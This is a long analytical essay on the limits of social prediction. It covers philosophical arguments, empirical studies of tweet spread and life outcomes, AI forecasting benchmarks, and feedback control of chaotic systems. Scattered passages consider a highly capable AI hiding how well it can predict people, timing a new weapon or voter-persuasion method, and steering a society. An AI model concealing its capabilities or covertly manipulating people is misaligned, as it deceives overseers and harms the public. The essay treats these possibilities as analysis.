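Scriven wanted to prove the stronger claim that some choices would be unpredictable even without randomness. In his example, a person's main aim is to do what the predictor does not expect. This person knows all the predictor's data and has enough time and computing power to repeat the predictor's calculation. If the data imply that he will turn left, he works this out and turns right. The data must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all. Scriven concluded, against Laplace, that physical laws could determine everything without making everything predictable.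 The argument applies equally to a computer, since a programmer could easily give it the same aim.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the avoider could finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more one computes, the more the other has to compute. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, because the avoider never finds out what to defy. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess. For any particular avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and for any particular predictor there could be such an avoider, but it doesn't follow that both could finish against each other.

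They also considered an avoider with no limit on computing. If such an avoider is possible, so is a predictor with no such limit, and unless both can finish their calculations, each will calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply seems right, and it implies that the more capable side has an advantage. A person could not repeat a superintelligence's calculation, so they could not defy its secret predictions in the way Scriven describes. They could still decide by tossing a coin, or defy a prediction they had learned about. Two equally capable AI systems might be unable to predict each other.

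Scriven also gives two reasons why a predictor's advantage might not last. First, acting on good predictions warns the opponent, who may then start choosing at random. He therefore advises a predictor with secret knowledge to save it for a very large gain. An AI system that followed this advice would leave few signs of how well it could predict people. Second, a public election forecast of Simon's kind works only because the forecaster knows how people would have voted without the forecast and how they will react to it, while the voters themselves know neither. One rich opponent who paid for the same polling could learn both and make the forecast wrong.

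### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

In 1935, nobody could have accurately described how a war between the United States and Japan would end. The war ended after the Americans dropped two atomic bombs, and physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. A forecaster who had described the bomb in enough detail to predict its effects would already have done much of the work of inventing it.

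The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, because knowing a discovery in advance would mean having already made it. He held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

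Popper's argument does not rule out all social prediction. A forecaster may be able to say that researchers will probably find a better battery within ten years without knowing what will be in it. Many social outcomes also do not depend on new discoveries, at least over a few months. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions.

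Popper's argument is weaker still against an agent that makes the discoveries itself. Suppose an AI system works out a new weapon or a new way to persuade voters years before anyone else would have. It doesn't need to predict when the discovery will be made. It can decide when to use the discovery and include the effects in its forecasts. For everyone else, the AI system creates exactly the uncertainty that Popper described.

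Popper's claim about a predictor's own results still applies to a very capable agent, which cannot know today what it will discover next year and so cannot fully predict its own plans. However intelligent it was, some discoveries would have to wait until it had built the equipment and run the experiments. Another agent of similar ability could also surprise it, but these limits would do little to protect people far less capable than either.

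### Scattered and unrecorded information

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy relies on is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly, so a central planner could never collect it all. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customers are about to move away, and a mechanic knows which machine is likely to break. Market prices let people respond to what others know without learning it themselves.

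Hayek extended the argument in a 1964 essay on complex phenomena, which arise when many parts influence one another. He thought science could often explain the general pattern of such phenomena but could not obtain all the facts needed to predict particular events. This limit rules out predicting the exact course of an economy but still allows some useful forecasts.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has applied Hayek's argument to AI in a working paper. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he believes AI will struggle with the same predictions as central planners did, because it will also lack enough data. One of his examples is love at first sight, which may depend on the weather that morning or a childhood event. Another is a challenge in which 160 research teams used years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict what would happen to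 them. Sunstein says the models did only slightly better than chance.

Sunstein's evidence supports a limit on what those teams could predict from those data, but it applies less to an agent that could read the families' messages or talk to them every day. He accepts that an AI system that knew everything could predict even the most complex events, and that a powerful one with rich data might give accurate ranges of probabilities. He expects some of these ranges to narrow as AI improves, though he thinks others never will by much. His claim is therefore mostly about access to data, which can change. Even a coin toss, which he thinks AI is unlikely to predict soon, may be predictable by a machine that can measure the coin in flight.

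Better reasoning can also partly substitute for better data. Scriven notes that two computers with the same data may make different predictions because only one has found the right generalisation. An AI system might infer facts from a person's purchases that she has never told anyone. It can also read market prices, which already summarise some of the scattered knowledge that Hayek described. An agent that only wants to profit from the market can keep using those prices, whereas a planner who replaces the market loses them.

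Some facts are missing because they don't exist yet. A voter who has never thought about a question may have no opinion on it until a canvasser asks, and her answer may depend on how the canvasser words it. No one could find that opinion in her earlier records, though the canvasser may be able to influence it. Collecting data can also change what people do, which is another form of reflexivity. People who know that someone is reading their messages may lie in them or stop writing them.

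Missing facts about individuals matter less for predicting totals if people decide independently. If a million voters each tossed a fair coin, nobody could predict any single vote, but each side's share would almost always be within 0.15 percentage points of 50%. This averaging can fail when people influence one another. In a cascade, where each person copies those who chose earlier, a few unrecorded choices at the start may decide what millions do. Sunstein's argument is therefore stronger for outcomes that depend on social influence than for those that add up many separate decisions.

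### How the obstacles compare

| Obstacle | Fixed for any forecaster? | Shrinks with better data? | Favours the more capable side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People react smoothly to a forecast | No | Yes, with data on how they react | Yes, if they trust it |
| The reaction jumps, so that no published forecast is right | Yes, while the forecast is public | No | Only if it can keep the forecast private |
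| An opponent randomises properly | Yes | No | No |
| An opponent tries to work out the prediction and defy it | No | Partly; computing power matters more | Yes |
| Nobody has yet made a relevant discovery | Only for the forecaster's own future discoveries | Partly, through experiments | Yes |
| Facts are scattered or unrecorded | No | Yes | Yes, if it has access to them |
| People have not yet formed an opinion | Partly | Partly, with data on similar people | Yes, if it can influence them |

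## Telling a hard limit from a poor forecaster

A forecast can fail because the forecaster was weak, or because nothing known at the time could have produced a better one. The prediction ceiling is the best accuracy any forecaster could reach with the information obtainable in advance. A superintelligence could predict better than the best human forecasters only where they fall short of this ceiling.

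A forecast can fail because the forecaster is poor or because no forecaster could do better, and the two failures can look the same. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts predicting a comet's return with predicting the roll of a die. Astronomers who get a comet's return wrong can correct their data or calculations. A gambler who gives each face of a die one chance in six will still be wrong about most rolls and has nothing to correct. The researchers complain that most claims about how predictable society is are too vague for anyone to check whether a case is more like the comet or the die.

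### A measure of luck

Martin and colleagues divide the causes of success into skill and luck. They define skill very broadly, as anything about a person or product that affects its success and that someone could in principle know beforehand, including its quality and how well it suits the moment. Luck is whatever remains. Their measure, F, is the share of the variation in success that is left among cases with equal skill:

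F = average variance among cases of equal skill ÷ variance among all cases

Suppose four posts on a social network get 0, 2, 8 and 10 shares. The average is 5, and the variance (the average squared distance from it) is 17. If an unknown user wrote the first two posts and a celebrity wrote the last two, their averages are 1 and 9 shares, and each post is one share away from its author's average. The remaining variance is 1, so F is 1/17, or about 0.06. But if one user wrote the posts with 0 and 10 shares and the other wrote those with 2 and 8, both average 5, so knowing the author doesn't help and F is 1. The share counts are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them alone how much luck was involved.

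F equals 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variance that a perfect model would explain. Exact forecasts have an R² of 1, and forecasts no better than always guessing the average have an R² of 0. A real model has only some of the relevant facts and uses them imperfectly, so its R² on new cases shows only that a perfect model's R² is at least that high. R² can make forecasts sound better than they are because it is based on squared errors. A model with an R² of 0.5 reduces the typical error by only 29%.

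The ceiling also depends on when the forecaster has to commit. It can be low before something starts and much higher a week later. A film's first-weekend takings are a good guide to its total, but a studio can't use them to decide which film to make. Martin and colleagues call forecasts that use early results "peeking" and exclude them from their study, though they accept that peeking is useful to someone who can still change a marketing campaign halfway through.

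### Predicting how far a tweet will spread

Twitter seemed a good place to look for a limit on prediction because researchers could get far more data about it than about most of social life. Martin and colleagues collected 852 million tweets that about 51 million users posted in February 2015. Each tweet linked to one of 100 popular English-language websites. The researchers trained models on the first three weeks of tweets to predict how many times other users would retweet each one, then tested the models on the last week.

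Facts about the content, such as the website, the subject and the time of posting, gave an R² close to zero, and adding the past success of the same link left it below 0.05. A few simple facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets for the user's last 200 tweets raised R² to 0.42 on the full data, and to 0.48 on the 183 million tweets for which the researchers had every feature. The remaining features made no appreciable difference, and the user's past success alone did almost as well as all the features together.

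The researchers infer from this plateau that much of the remaining variation is luck. If the model were missing something important, they would expect some of the extra features to capture part of it. This is reasonable but not conclusive, as they admit, because the extra features may all have missed the same thing. For example, the model classified a story by its website and the words in its title, without using the article's text, so it could not distinguish a funny article from a dull one on the same subject. The best earlier Twitter result they cite had an R² of about 0.34, which someone might also have mistaken for the limit.

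That earlier model, by Bakshy and colleagues, was nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that among tweets with the same forecast, the average result was very close to that forecast.

### Perfect knowledge in a simulated network

To find out what a perfect forecaster could achieve, Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of 7 million users. A post starts with one user. Whenever someone shares it, each of their neighbours shares it too with a fixed probability, called its infectiousness, and the spread ends when nobody new shares it. The researchers chose 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, and ran each combination 1,000 times, for 8 billion runs in all. Luck accounts for the variation among the 1,000 runs of a combination, because they all had the same starting user and the same post.

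When every post was equally infectious, at a level that matched the average spread on Twitter, the perfect forecaster reached an R² of 0.93. This ceiling fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied between posts by just 15%, even though the forecaster still knew each post's infectiousness exactly. This is probably because more infectious posts vary more in how far they spread, so including them adds variation that nobody can predict.

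Small mistakes about a post's infectiousness lowered the score further. In one set of runs, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical mistake rose from 20% to 30% of the true value. Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to what they achieved with real tweets, and probably even lower in other social systems, where data are harder to get.

However, the perfect forecaster in the simulation knows only who posts and how infectious the post is. Whether a particular neighbour shares it is random by design. A real user may share a post because she is awake, bored and angry about its subject, and an agent that could read her phone might know all three. The simulation therefore shows how much luck remains for a forecaster who knows the author and the post, but not how much would remain for one who also knew the audience.

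The researchers acknowledge that their network is much simpler than a real one and that R² is sensitive to a few extreme cases. Because R² squares the errors, one badly misjudged viral tweet can outweigh thousands of correct forecasts for tweets that barely spread. The ceiling might be different if the task were to identify the most popular tweets rather than estimate how far every tweet spreads.

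### One problem, 160 teams

Another way to rule out a weak forecaster is to give many forecasters the same problem. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the Fragile Families Challenge, which Sunstein used as an example of the limits of AI. Social scientists had followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, interviewing the parents, and later the children and their teachers, and testing the children at home. The organisers gave each team 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, nearly all from before the child turned ten. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

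The teams built their models using the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back the rest to test the forecasts, so no team could do well by fitting its model to chance patterns in the data it had seen.

The best forecasts of grades and material hardship had an R² of about 0.2, and the best forecasts of the other four outcomes had an R² of about 0.05. The typical error was about 11% smaller than from predicting the average for every family for grades and hardship, and about 3% smaller for the other outcomes. Sunstein's summary that the models did only slightly better than chance is fair for those other outcomes. A model that used only four facts did almost as well as the best of the 160 entries and better than many of them. The facts were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to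 it.

The forecasts also resembled one another. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Combining them didn't help much because averaging only cancels errors that differ between forecasters. Nearly every team did well on most families and badly on the same few, typically those with results far from the average, such as a child's unusually high grades.

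A better statistician would probably not have predicted much more accurately from these data, but the data had large gaps. The organisers removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and the teams had almost nothing about the six years between the last full set of interviews and the outcomes. If a parent lost a job because an employer closed in the child's fifteenth year, no fact about the child's first nine years would have revealed it. The teams also had outcomes for only about 2,100 families, fewer than the number of facts about each family, so weak patterns were hard to tell from coincidences. And because families reported the outcomes themselves, even a forecaster who knew a child's true grades would sometimes have been wrong about the reported grades.

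Salganik and colleagues limit their conclusion to these outcomes, data and families. They also note a puzzle, since researchers had published more than 750 articles using the same study. Either the researchers understood these lives less well than they thought, or someone can understand what affects a life without being able to predict it. The second is certainly possible. A doctor may know that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing which smokers will get it, and can still reduce the number of cases by persuading people to quit.

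### What skill adds

Another test is to compare forecasters of unequal ability on the same questions. If the best do much better than the rest, the rest were below the limit. If the best do hardly any better, everyone may be close to the limit, or everyone may be missing the same information.

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

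This gain would be surprising if chaos were what limited the ordinary forecasters. By the horizon formula, a forecaster whose starting error was a tenth of the largest tolerable error would have to cut it to a hundred-thousandth of that tolerable error to predict five times as far ahead. Superforecasters read much the same news as everyone else, so they are unlikely to know the state of the world ten thousand times more precisely. The ordinary forecasters probably made poor use of what they knew, and their errors were largely reducible.

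*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that even experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. But superforecasters do not always beat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts made in 2022 by 169 people, including superforecasters and experts. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters' advantage may fade over two or three years, or the experts' knowledge may have made up for their lack of practice, but it is hard to tell from 38 questions. The tie also does not show how close either group came to the best accuracy possible.

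### AI forecasters catch up

AI forecasters make the comparison more useful because they have improved quickly and answer the same questions as people. Most are general language models with software that searches the news, gathers data and combines several answers into a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch, in July 2026, how likely Americans were to catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system used several sub-agents, read at least 16 websites and answered 7% after five minutes. Its reasons included the 200 or more viruses that cause colds and 50 years of failed vaccine research.

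Nobody can check that answer until 2040. If an AI model is tested on past events instead, its training data may contain the answers, or a careless web search may turn them up. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, found that the best models at the time were less accurate than superforecasters.

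In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this gap had probably closed. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask about regularly updated figures, such as share prices, and an AI system first matched superforecasters on these in May. Market questions come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

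The claim of parity means only that the institute found no reliable difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one it saw. The superforecasters had also made their forecasts back in July 2024, on different questions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two sets, but admits that it becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

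Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss their forecasts in teams and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute confirms that the human forecasts date from 2024. The article also points out that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data. An earlier Good Judgment article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that the questions with known answers were mostly those with the shortest time spans.

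### Copying the market

Good Judgment's other objection is that an AI system may be repeating what people have already worked out. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects how likely the traders think it is. ForecastBench shows its entrants a recent price for each market question. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, where 1 is the maximum.

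Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a ForecastBench entrant would score by copying the market price. ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). It adjusts this score for the difficulty of the questions and rescales it so that always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. On market questions in August 2026, copying the price would have earned 70.9 points, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse than the market price. None did clearly better once Dominus had allowed for the number of tests.

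Much of the apparent skill of weaker models came from the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the search tools of the top entrants, scored about 68 points with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. The superforecasters also had the price, and some of them wrote that they relied on it. So the best people and the best AI systems may have scored close together because they are near the limit of what can be predicted, or only because both started from the same price. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge agreed with one another for a similar reason.

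The market price is probably not the most accurate forecast possible. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, where lower is better. Half of all market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so forecasters have little room to do better on those questions. The average entrant came closest to the market, or beat it, on questions where the traders were least certain.

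Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which the AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and by its own explanations it relied heavily on market prices. An agent that can only match the market can't make money by betting against it. It might still profit from forecasts on subjects that have no market, though it would have no prices to copy there.

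### People against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a stricter comparison in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, combining each team's forecasts into one. In the table, a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The scores up to spring 2026 are from Metaculus, and the last is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

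| Tournament | Bots' average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year and then almost caught up with the professionals. In the spring they did better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these groups of questions are small. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the spring, and Wilson reports that four did so in the summer.

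Adding more bots made the team score worse instead of bringing it closer to a ceiling. In the summer, the top ten together scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots moved the combined forecast away from the better bots' forecasts.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, with people third and fourth, among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered about four months and included the price of oil and the spread of a virus outbreak beyond a cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for about two thousand dollars, and it beat companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026),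 by a forecaster who works with one of those companies, Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

The same forecaster gives a reason to think that AI systems still have room to improve. Some of their faults are simple, such as failing to open web pages that people can read. Their main advantage is that they can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents of the Ethiopian election board. Gains like this come from obtaining more information as well as from better reasoning, and nobody knows how much more of the world's scattered information a faster reader could use.

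Fast, cheap forecasts could be valuable even if they are no more accurate. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An agent that could forecast a hundred thousand small decisions slightly better than chance might gain more than a rival that forecast ten large ones very well.

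### What the AI tests leave out

None of these tests covers forecasts over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still do better than AI over such periods, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. An average over mixed questions is also a poor guide to any one subject. *AIA Forecaster* notes that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings and that one of the Metaculus series includes podcast rankings.

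An agent that wants to influence events needs to know what would happen if it did one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. The systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

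Even a correct conditional forecast may not help someone decide what to do. Suppose voters turn to the Democrats when they sense a recession coming. Crashes would then be more common after Democratic victories even if the victories had no effect on the market. An agent that helped the Republicans win to prevent a crash would waste its effort. To choose well, it would have to separate the election's effect on the market from the effects of whatever tends to accompany the result.

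### How to look for a ceiling

The first requirement is a fair baseline to compare the forecaster against. Fewer than 3% of the cascades in the Twitter study reached ten people or more, so always predicting "fewer than ten" would have been right more than 97% of the time, with no information about the tweet. On a prediction market, the baseline is the market price.

The next step is to add information and better reasoning until the forecasts stop improving. It is best to change one at a time, to see which helps. This is easier with AI systems than with people, who can't forget a result once they have learned it. As Hindustan Times explains, developers can erase a bot's memory and have it forecast the same past event again with different data or instructions. But they must make sure that neither the training data nor the search results contain the answer. If they keep adjusting a bot to the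 same past events, it may also overfit, as GraphCast may have done.

A plateau in accuracy is stronger evidence of a hard limit if it persists when forecasters use new kinds of information. If people with private sources, AI systems with different training and models using unrelated data all stopped improving at the same accuracy, a shared blind spot would be a less likely explanation, though a later forecaster might still find a source that none of them had considered.

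Rerunning the process gives a more direct answer. If the same starting conditions lead to very different results, the variation between runs gives an estimate of F without requiring a good forecaster. Researchers have done this with people by letting separate groups of listeners choose among the same songs. The estimate still depends on what the experimenters hold fixed, since a forecaster who knew the listeners in each group might predict some of the differences that looked like luck. This method can't be used for wars or national elections because nobody can rerun them.

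Finally, a verdict requires enough cases. In spring 2026 the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points over 99 questions, but the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. If the lead and the variation between questions stayed the same, it would take about 830 questions to tell the two teams apart. Elections are much less frequent. It would take about a dozen comparable contests, or 24 years of elections held every two years, to tell a forecaster who rightly gives a party about an 80% chance of winning from one who wrongly gives it about 50%.

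Having many forecasters creates the opposite problem, because some will look good by luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That return was the sixth-best in the market's history and drew public attention because it was so unusual, so it is hard to say how much of it was skill. In ForecastBench, Dominus found about 90 entries that might have been no better or worse than the market. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, luck alone would have made about two look better. The two that did were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Other people had singled out both before he ran his tests, so luck is a less likely explanation for them than for two names picked from the list afterwards.

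## Controlling a system that cannot be predicted far ahead

In engineering, feedback control means steering a system by repeatedly measuring it and correcting its deviations. A driver on a motorway does this when she sees the car drift, turns the wheel a little and looks again. She can be fairly sure that the car will still be in its lane in ten minutes, even though she can't say how she will be holding the wheel then. Keeping the car in its lane takes much less foresight than predicting where it would go if she let go of the wheel.

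### Correcting errors before they grow

Suppose an agent wants to keep some quantity at zero, but any deviation doubles at each step. The agent can measure the deviation to within 0.001, and it loses control if the deviation passes 1. If it measures once and then does not intervene, a deviation too small to detect can grow to 1.024 after ten steps.

The agent can control this system by measuring the deviation at every step and subtracting twice the reading. For example, if the true deviation is 0.0015 and the agent reads 0.001, the deviation doubles to 0.003, the agent subtracts 0.002, and 0.001 remains. The deviation left after each step is twice the error in the reading, so if readings are accurate to within 0.001, the deviation never exceeds 0.002, even after a million steps. The agent can therefore predict the system's state to within 0.002, although it can't predict which corrections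 it will make.

If the readings arrive late, the agent has to calculate forward from an old one, and the error in that reading doubles with each step of delay. With a delay of d steps, the deviation can reach

0.001 × 2^(d+1)

This is 0.512 for a delay of eight steps and 1.024 for a delay of nine, at which point the agent has lost control. So the agent needs a forecast to maintain control, but only one that covers the delay.

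New disturbances also affect most real systems after the last reading. The table gives the largest possible deviation with no new disturbances and with one of up to 0.01 at every step.

| Delay in steps | No new disturbances | New disturbances | New disturbances, but perfect readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| 6 | 0.128 | 1.398 | 1.270 |
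| 9 | 1.024 | 11.254 | 10.230 |

Speed and precision can make up for each other only up to a point. When nothing new disturbs the system, readings a thousand times more precise let the agent cope with a delay of 18 steps instead of eight. When there are new disturbances, the agent fails at a delay of six steps even with perfect readings, because an old reading contains nothing about what has happened since.

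How long the agent can wait also depends on how large a correction it can make. If it can subtract at most 0.1 per step, it can't recover from a deviation of 0.12, which doubles to 0.24 and is still 0.14 after the correction. A deviation that starts at 0.001 passes 0.1 in seven steps, so this agent has to act before then. An agent ten times as strong could wait three steps longer. The horizon formula gives the time that the agent can safely leave the system alone if D now stands for the largest deviation it can still push back.

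### Holding a chaotic system on a chosen path

In this example, an uncorrected deviation grows forever. A chaotic system instead moves within limits and keeps returning close to earlier states. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) found a way to use these returns to control it.

A chaotic system typically has infinitely many paths that repeat exactly. The system never stays on one for long, because the slightest error carries it away, but it often passes nearby. The controller records the system for a while, finds some of these paths and picks the one that best suits its purpose. It then waits until the system comes close to that path, and keeps the system there by slightly adjusting one setting each time round.

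Ott and colleagues tested the method on a formula called the Hénon map, which produces a series of numbers:

next value = A − (current value)² + 0.3 × previous value

With A at 1.4, the numbers jump about without settling. But if two in a row are 0.884, every later one is too. This repeating path is unstable. If the current value is 0.894 instead, the next is about 0.866, so the error nearly doubles, from 0.010 too high to 0.018 too low. Raising A by 0.018 for that one step would bring the next value back to 0.884. Ott and colleagues use a slightly subtler rule, which steers the system toward states from which it returns to the path by itself.

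A controller limited to smaller nudges has to wait for the system to come closer to the target path. The formula in *Controlling Chaos* implies that, in this example, nudges a tenth as large make the average wait about 15 times as long. Random noise can also knock the system off the path and restart the wait, so the method is useful only if that happens rarely.

The controller doesn't need to know the system's equations. A long enough record of a single measured quantity can reveal the system's repeating paths and how it responds near them. Ott and colleagues regard chaos as an advantage because small nudges can hold a chaotic system on any of many different paths, whereas similar nudges only slightly alter a system that already repeats itself.

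Experimenters soon confirmed that this works outside a computer. In 1990 they made small changes to one setting to hold a chaotically swaying magnetic metal ribbon in a motion that repeated every cycle or every two cycles, and they could switch between the two at will. Some systems run too fast for the equipment to measure, calculate and act within a cycle. For these, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, calculate each adjustment one or more cycles ahead, using a short forecast to make up for the delay.

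The method would be much harder to use on a society. Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues, in *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, extended it to systems with more variables, but the controller still has to wait for the system to come close to the chosen path. If three independent quantities are each close to their targets a tenth of the time, all three are close about one time in a thousand. With twenty quantities, it is one time in 10^20. A society whose habits and technology keep changing may never come back to the path. To steer a society, an agent would have to push it towards the target rather than wait for it to come close.

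### The dispute over pinball

Heninger calculated that nobody can predict a pinball's path for more than twelve bounces among the discs. He concluded more generally that an agent that cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that does consistently well. Some people are very good at pinball, but Heninger thought this supported his case, because they succeed by avoiding the part of the table where they can't predict the ball. They catch it with the flippers, the two bats at the bottom of the table, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

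The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that the limit on predicting an untouched pinball does not limit a player's score. Experts can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are tired. Someone who badly needed a high score also wouldn't have to play properly. Gwern's suggestions include steering the ball with magnets, opening the back of the machine to reprogram it, paying a professional to play and faking a photograph of the score.

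Gwern also gave examples in which speed makes up for poor foresight. The Ishikawa laboratory in Japan has a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching the opponent's hand through a high-speed camera and forming the winning shape in time. Such a robot would also beat the hider who tosses a coin in matching pennies, if it could see the coin before choosing. Experimental fusion reactors called tokamaks use fast automatic controls to hold a hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A pendulum can stand upside down without any measurement if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

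Heninger's general lesson is false, because an expert needs to predict the ball only from one flip to the next, and can do that thousands of times in a row. Heninger is right that a player who launches the ball among the discs and then leaves it alone cannot plan a thirteenth bounce, however clever he is. Experts who use the flip-by-flip method also give up any result that would require the ball to be among the discs.

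A player could control the ball even among the discs with a camera that located it to within a tenth of a millimetre and a magnet that corrected its path after every bounce. If errors grew fivefold between corrections, the ball would stay within about half a millimetre of its intended path. The original method of Ott and colleagues does not apply directly to frictionless systems such as Heninger's table, but *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* extends it to them.

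Gwern overstates one point, that a system that is very sensitive at some moments must be very insensitive at others, so an agent can concentrate on a few critical points. That may be true of some systems, but with the discs every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, and a controller that stopped correcting for several bounces would lose control of the ball. The tricks for cheating also depend on nobody guarding the machine, since an arcade owner who sees a customer unscrewing the back will throw him out.

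### A remark attributed to von Neumann

Gwern's reply refers to the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to use computers to control the weather. Many people credit him with the remark "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Scientific Russia lists a version of it among his quotations without a source. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the wording to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was describing from memory a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. Von Neumann does seem to have had the ambition, since he listed weather modification as a possible result when he applied for funds for the computer forecasts of 1950, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022).

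Forecasts have improved greatly since then, but nobody can steer a hurricane. An unstable system responds strongly to small pushes, as von Neumann hoped, but it responds just as strongly to every stray gust. A controller has to find and correct the effects of those gusts over a whole ocean before they grow, and instability does not make the necessary measurements any easier.

### When short-range forecasts are enough

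In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2018) ask how much a decision-maker gains from forecasts at different ranges when she can revise her decisions later. One of their examples is a firm that chooses how much to produce without knowing future prices.

In each period, the firm loses money in proportion to the square of the gap between its output and the best output for that period. Changing its output also costs money, in proportion to the square of the change, so one change of ten units costs ten times as much as ten changes of one unit. The firm therefore has a reason to look ahead, because early warning lets it change gradually.

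The best policy is to set output at a weighted average of its present level and the levels the firm expects to be best now and in each later period. Millner and Heyen give a formula for the weights. If changes are expensive (a cost setting of 3, which they call fairly large) and the firm values each period at 95% of the one before, 58% of the weight goes to the present level. The expected best level for the current period gets 19%, and the one for the next period gets 11%. The weight falls by almost half with each further period, to less than 0.05% for the period ten steps ahead.

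Millner and Heyen then imagine that the decision-maker has a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy to divide among the different ranges. She would spend most of it on forecasts one to four steps ahead and, even if changes were very expensive, very little on forecasts more than ten steps ahead. A step is the time between forecasts, so ten steps might be ten days for the weather or two and a half years for quarterly forecasts of inflation. She would spend so little on long-range forecasts because every distant event eventually becomes a near one, and by then she will have had many newer forecasts of it. This outweighs the greater uncertainty of the distant future, which makes better long-range forecasts look more valuable when considered alone.

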